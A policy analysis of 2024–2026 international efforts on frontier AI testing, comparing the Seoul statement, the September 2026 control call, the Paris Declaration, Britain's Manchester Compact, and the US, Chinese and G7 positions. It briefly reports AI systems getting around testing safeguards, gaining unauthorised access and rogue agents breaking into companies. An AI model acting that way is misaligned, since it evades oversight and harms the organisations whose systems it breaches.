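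In May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent in Seoul on the science of AI safety. They wanted their technical methods to be complementary and interoperable. Complementary methods can differ, so one institute might test models' hacking ability while another tests their safeguards in several languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of this statement six months later.

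The US joined both statements under President Biden. The Trump administration has kept the US in the Network but views international bodies differently.

### The September 2026 call

Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published on 21 September. The Dutch government published the call the next day, by which time the number of countries had reached 21, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories warned that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They made three requests:

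- Companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to "trusted evaluation".
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

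The first request has limited force because the leaders addressed it to companies and did not promise laws of their own. Only a law can make a test mandatory for an unwilling company. The EU already had such a law, and Australia announced one in November.

The second request comes closest to reciprocal acceptance. A country without an AI institute could get access to trusted evaluation by relying on a foreign result or by hiring an evaluator, and the signatories did not choose between these. The institution in the third request would set standards and help with verification, so it is more like the proposed International AI Organization than a shared laboratory.

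The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed the call by 22 September, according to Stanciuc. Developers in the US and China build most frontier models. The UK, which has one of the most experienced testers, had not signed even though Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI.

### The Paris Declaration

Britain, France and Japan did sign a more technical text seven weeks later. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, commits nine governments and nine companies to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and results.

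Governments have now promised to use a common report format, close to the one Christoph proposed in February. But they did not say what it would contain or when they would start using it. Each government will also decide for itself which findings are sensitive, so two institutes could complete the same form but omit different findings.

The developers that signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, agreed to support independent evaluation where appropriate, but only in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". OpenAI could therefore sign without improving the terms it gives outside evaluators. Google and Meta are not listed as signatories.

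The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". Because the wording includes "recognized", a regulator could adopt a standard written abroad, but it would still not have to accept a foreign evaluator's finding that a model met that standard.

The text and its signatories were still changing after the announcement. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, not including Britain, Japan or Sierra Leone, and invites new endorsements. It also lacks a reference to verification that the Dutch copy includes among the urgent priorities.

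The table compares the two sets of signatures, as published on 21–22 September and 10 November, with membership of the Network.

| Government | In the Network | September call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK, France, Japan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Australia, Kenya, Singapore, European Commission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finland, Netherlands | Through the EU | Yes | Yes |
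| Germany, Spain | Through the EU | Yes | No |
| Norway, Bahrain | No | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | No | No |
| China, India | No | No | No |

Canada is the only Network member that signed both the September call and the Paris text in its own right. The split between the other members probably does not reflect a deep disagreement, because the Paris signatories listed the September call among the efforts they were building on. Britain, France and Japan may have preferred a text that asked for comparable methods without mentioning mandatory tests or a new institution.

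### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November Burnham proposed four "guardrails" for the Manchester Compact, Britain's planned G20 agreement on AI. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the reach of bad actors (Prime Minister's Office).

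The third guardrail matters most for common testing. METR, Accenture and UK AISI could all claim to be independent experts, though on very different grounds. Burnham did not specify who would choose the experts, whether developers would have to admit them, or whether one country would have to accept the findings of another country's experts.

Business Quarter reports that the British government has rejected compulsory checks on frontier AI models at home, partly because frontier development is concentrated in the US and China. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, objected to Britain acting alone, so seeking the same checks through the G20 is consistent with that position. But Britain would be asking other countries to support a practice that it has not put into its own law.

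Britain also has a practical reason to want an international agreement. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue that UK AISI's voluntary access to new models has been under threat. If the G20 agreed that independent experts must be able to check developers, UK AISI could at least point to a promise by the American government when it asked for access to a model.

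The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is due to publish international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026). As of early December there was no public sign of them. The standards will probably be voluntary, since the institute said in October that it planned to develop best practice with industry that could later inform formal technical standards.

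Britain has meanwhile made smaller arrangements. On 12 November it agreed with Norway to share best practice on AI security, testing and evaluation, and to look for other ways to cooperate. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. Norway would learn how UK AISI tests models, but neither country would have to use the other's results.

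### The United States and the G20

The US holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and has used it to argue against new AI institutions. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that a White House official set out this position before a meeting of ministers in North Carolina in September. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. Stan points out that the G20 cannot compel anyone, but governments cite its agreed language when they act at home. A sentence in the Miami communiqué opposing new bodies could therefore make a shared testing facility harder to start, even among countries that want one.

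G20 ministers reached consensus on 2 September on principles under six headings, including policies that favour innovation, workforce training, and "AI for standards and standards for AI", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). None is specifically about testing frontier models, though the heading on standards could one day include standards for evaluations.

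The US does test models at home. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised its secret, voluntary testing framework weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies. Testing at home is consistent with resisting common testing if the administration wants to keep control of tests of American models, since an international body might reach a different conclusion about the same model.

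Foreign governments may not know which American agency to approach. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the June executive order does not directly mention testing. The order gives NIST, which houses CAISI, only a consultative role in early access to models. As of August, it was unclear whether that access would be used in CAISI's evaluations. A British official who negotiated an exchange of results with CAISI might therefore receive no results from the classified tests.

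The US is willing to organise other countries for its own purposes. Tanner and colleagues describe Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories after a summit in June. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan joined at that summit, and three months later all four signed the call for control of frontier models.

An acceptance agreement might conflict less with the American position than an international testing body would. The 1998 agreement with Europe, for example, created no new regulator. The administration might like a deal that let an American evaluator run the tests the AI Act requires. It would probably be less keen to accept European tests in return, particularly if that meant adopting legal duties it opposes.

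### China's alternative

China supports an international institution more openly than the US does, and would like to host it. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for a system of tests and assessments based on levels of risk, and supported discussing an international governance body within the UN.

Premier Li Qiang then proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. At a conference in Shanghai a year later, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it, and the city is its tentative headquarters, according to Tanner and colleagues. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. That could include helping members test models, but there is no clear sign that the organization will run evaluations or require members to accept them.

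In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched a separate initiative that deals more directly with testing. It asks organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarking resources. The Network does some similar work, but its members are government institutes and none of them is from China.

If both efforts grow, countries could end up with two sets of tests. A developer selling in both groups would have to put its models through both sets, and a small country that belonged to both groups might receive two incompatible scores for one model. The groups could avoid some of this without a common institution by running a few of the same tasks on the same downloadable models, so that outsiders could see how the scores relate.

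### The G7's trusted partners

The G7 includes the US and several of its closest allies, but not China. Its leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme at their June 2026 meeting in Évian, France, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Such a scheme would presumably concern which countries or organisations can access sensitive AI. That is a separate question from whose tests other states accept, although a country can't test a model properly without access to it.

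Tanner and colleagues report that, apart from child safety, the G7 leaders' discussions of AI centred on supply chains, AI infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The leaders' final texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, although the G7 had updated its reporting framework in May. Developers use that framework to describe voluntarily how they manage risks. The leaders wanted a harmonised, interoperable approach to protecting children online, so the G7 countries, including the US, can support common rules when the subject is less sensitive than the abilities of frontier models.

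### What each proposal asks for

| Proposal | Common standards | Shared results | A new institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | "In due course" | Where relevant | No |
| Seoul statement of intent, 2024 | Compatible methods | Information on models, where appropriate | No, but it led to the Network |
| September 2026 call | Yes | Reports of serious incidents | To be explored through the UN |
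| Paris Declaration | Yes | Non-sensitive findings in one format | No, only a shared repository |
| Manchester Compact | Details due from UK AISI | Openness about risks and incidents | Not so far |
| US position at the G20 | Under one of six headings | No | Opposed |
| China's proposals | Pooled benchmarks | Pooled evaluation capabilities | Yes, in Shanghai |
| G7 discussions in Évian | For child safety | Incident sharing discussed | No |

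None of these promises would have governments accept foreign tests. The most detailed one, made in Paris, would make results easier to compare, and a regulator could then choose to rely on foreign ones. Governments may have avoided the subject because many have no compulsory test that a foreign result could replace. They may also want to see how well common methods work before giving up any discretion.

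### A small group of allies

A coalition can get access to a frontier model to test it through the government of the country where the developer is based, or by setting conditions for sale in its members' markets. It can test any downloadable model without permission.

If the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and Japan formed a small group, they could test unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with Washington's cooperation. They could also test Chinese models that are available to download, but probably not unreleased ones.

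The five would have to trust one another with hazardous test questions and perhaps classified benchmarks. Their intelligence services already exchange secrets, which should help. But the White House's request to withhold models from British testers in September shows that even a close ally cannot count on access. The group would need a promise that members would test a model at the same time, or at least that the first tester could not delay the others indefinitely.

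Reciprocal acceptance would have little legal effect in this group until more of its members had compulsory tests. Until then, members would mostly share expertise and warnings. That could still be valuable if, for example, American testers found a way to bypass a model's safeguards and Japan learned of it the same day.

### A wide coalition without the US

At least 24 countries and the European Commission have signed the September call or the Paris Declaration. A coalition of these signatories would have some developers of its own, such as Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada. But the US and China account for roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to figures from a UN scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. That leaves about 10% for everyone else, so the coalition would mainly be testing other countries' models.

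The coalition's leverage over developers would come from the size of its market. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, with 3% from one country and 30% from the whole coalition, and complying with a testing law would cost it $1 billion in delayed sales (these figures are invented). Leaving the one country would cost $600 million, so the developer might leave. Leaving the coalition would cost $6 billion, so it would probably stay and take the test. Reynolds's worry about losing access to foreign models is therefore a much better argument against a British law than against a joint one.

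A coalition's large market does not help it test a model if the developer's own government forbids the developer to cooperate. The US could let a company sell its public product in Europe but stop it from giving testers the version without safeguards. The coalition could then test the public product and accept less certainty about what the model can do, or refuse to let its citizens use the product. Members might disagree about which was worse.

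Most members would also have to trust a few testers, chiefly UK AISI, Singapore's institute and the EU AI Office, and would probably expect something in return. During consultations for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner and colleagues). Kenya, for example, might accept the AI Office's results more readily if Kenyan staff had helped run the tests and could read the logs.

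This coalition is the best placed to start legally accepting each other's tests, because it includes the EU, which already requires evaluations, and Australia, which plans to. The two could start with one kind of test and let other members join as they pass their own laws.

### The US and China together

An arrangement that included both the United States and China would cover the countries with about 90% of that computing power, and nearly all frontier models. It would meet the condition that Chatham House sets for global guardrails, but the two governments would have to trust each other more than they have so far. Each might suspect the other of hiding its models' abilities, using tests to steal secrets, or publicising flaws to help its own companies. CAISI's published criticism of DeepSeek's models would probably strengthen that last suspicion in Beijing.

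The United States and China could begin by accepting each other's warnings, which require less trust than reassurances. If a Chinese institute reported that a Chinese model had broken into a test network, American officials would have little reason to think China had invented the result.

The two governments could also test the same downloadable model under one protocol and compare the results, as the Network's members did with Llama in 2024. Neither would have to reveal an unreleased model, and a large gap in the scores would give their experts something concrete to discuss. Tests of unreleased models would be much harder to share. A neutral country that both governments trusted would still need the full versions of those models, and each government would worry that the other had an agent in the laboratory.

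The United States and China both take part in the G20 and in the UN dialogue, which next meets in New York in May 2027. Because the United States opposes new institutions and China wants one in Shanghai, they are more likely to agree on a reporting channel or a shared protocol than on a common testing body. The other two coalitions could go ahead without them and leave their report formats and protocols open for either country to use.
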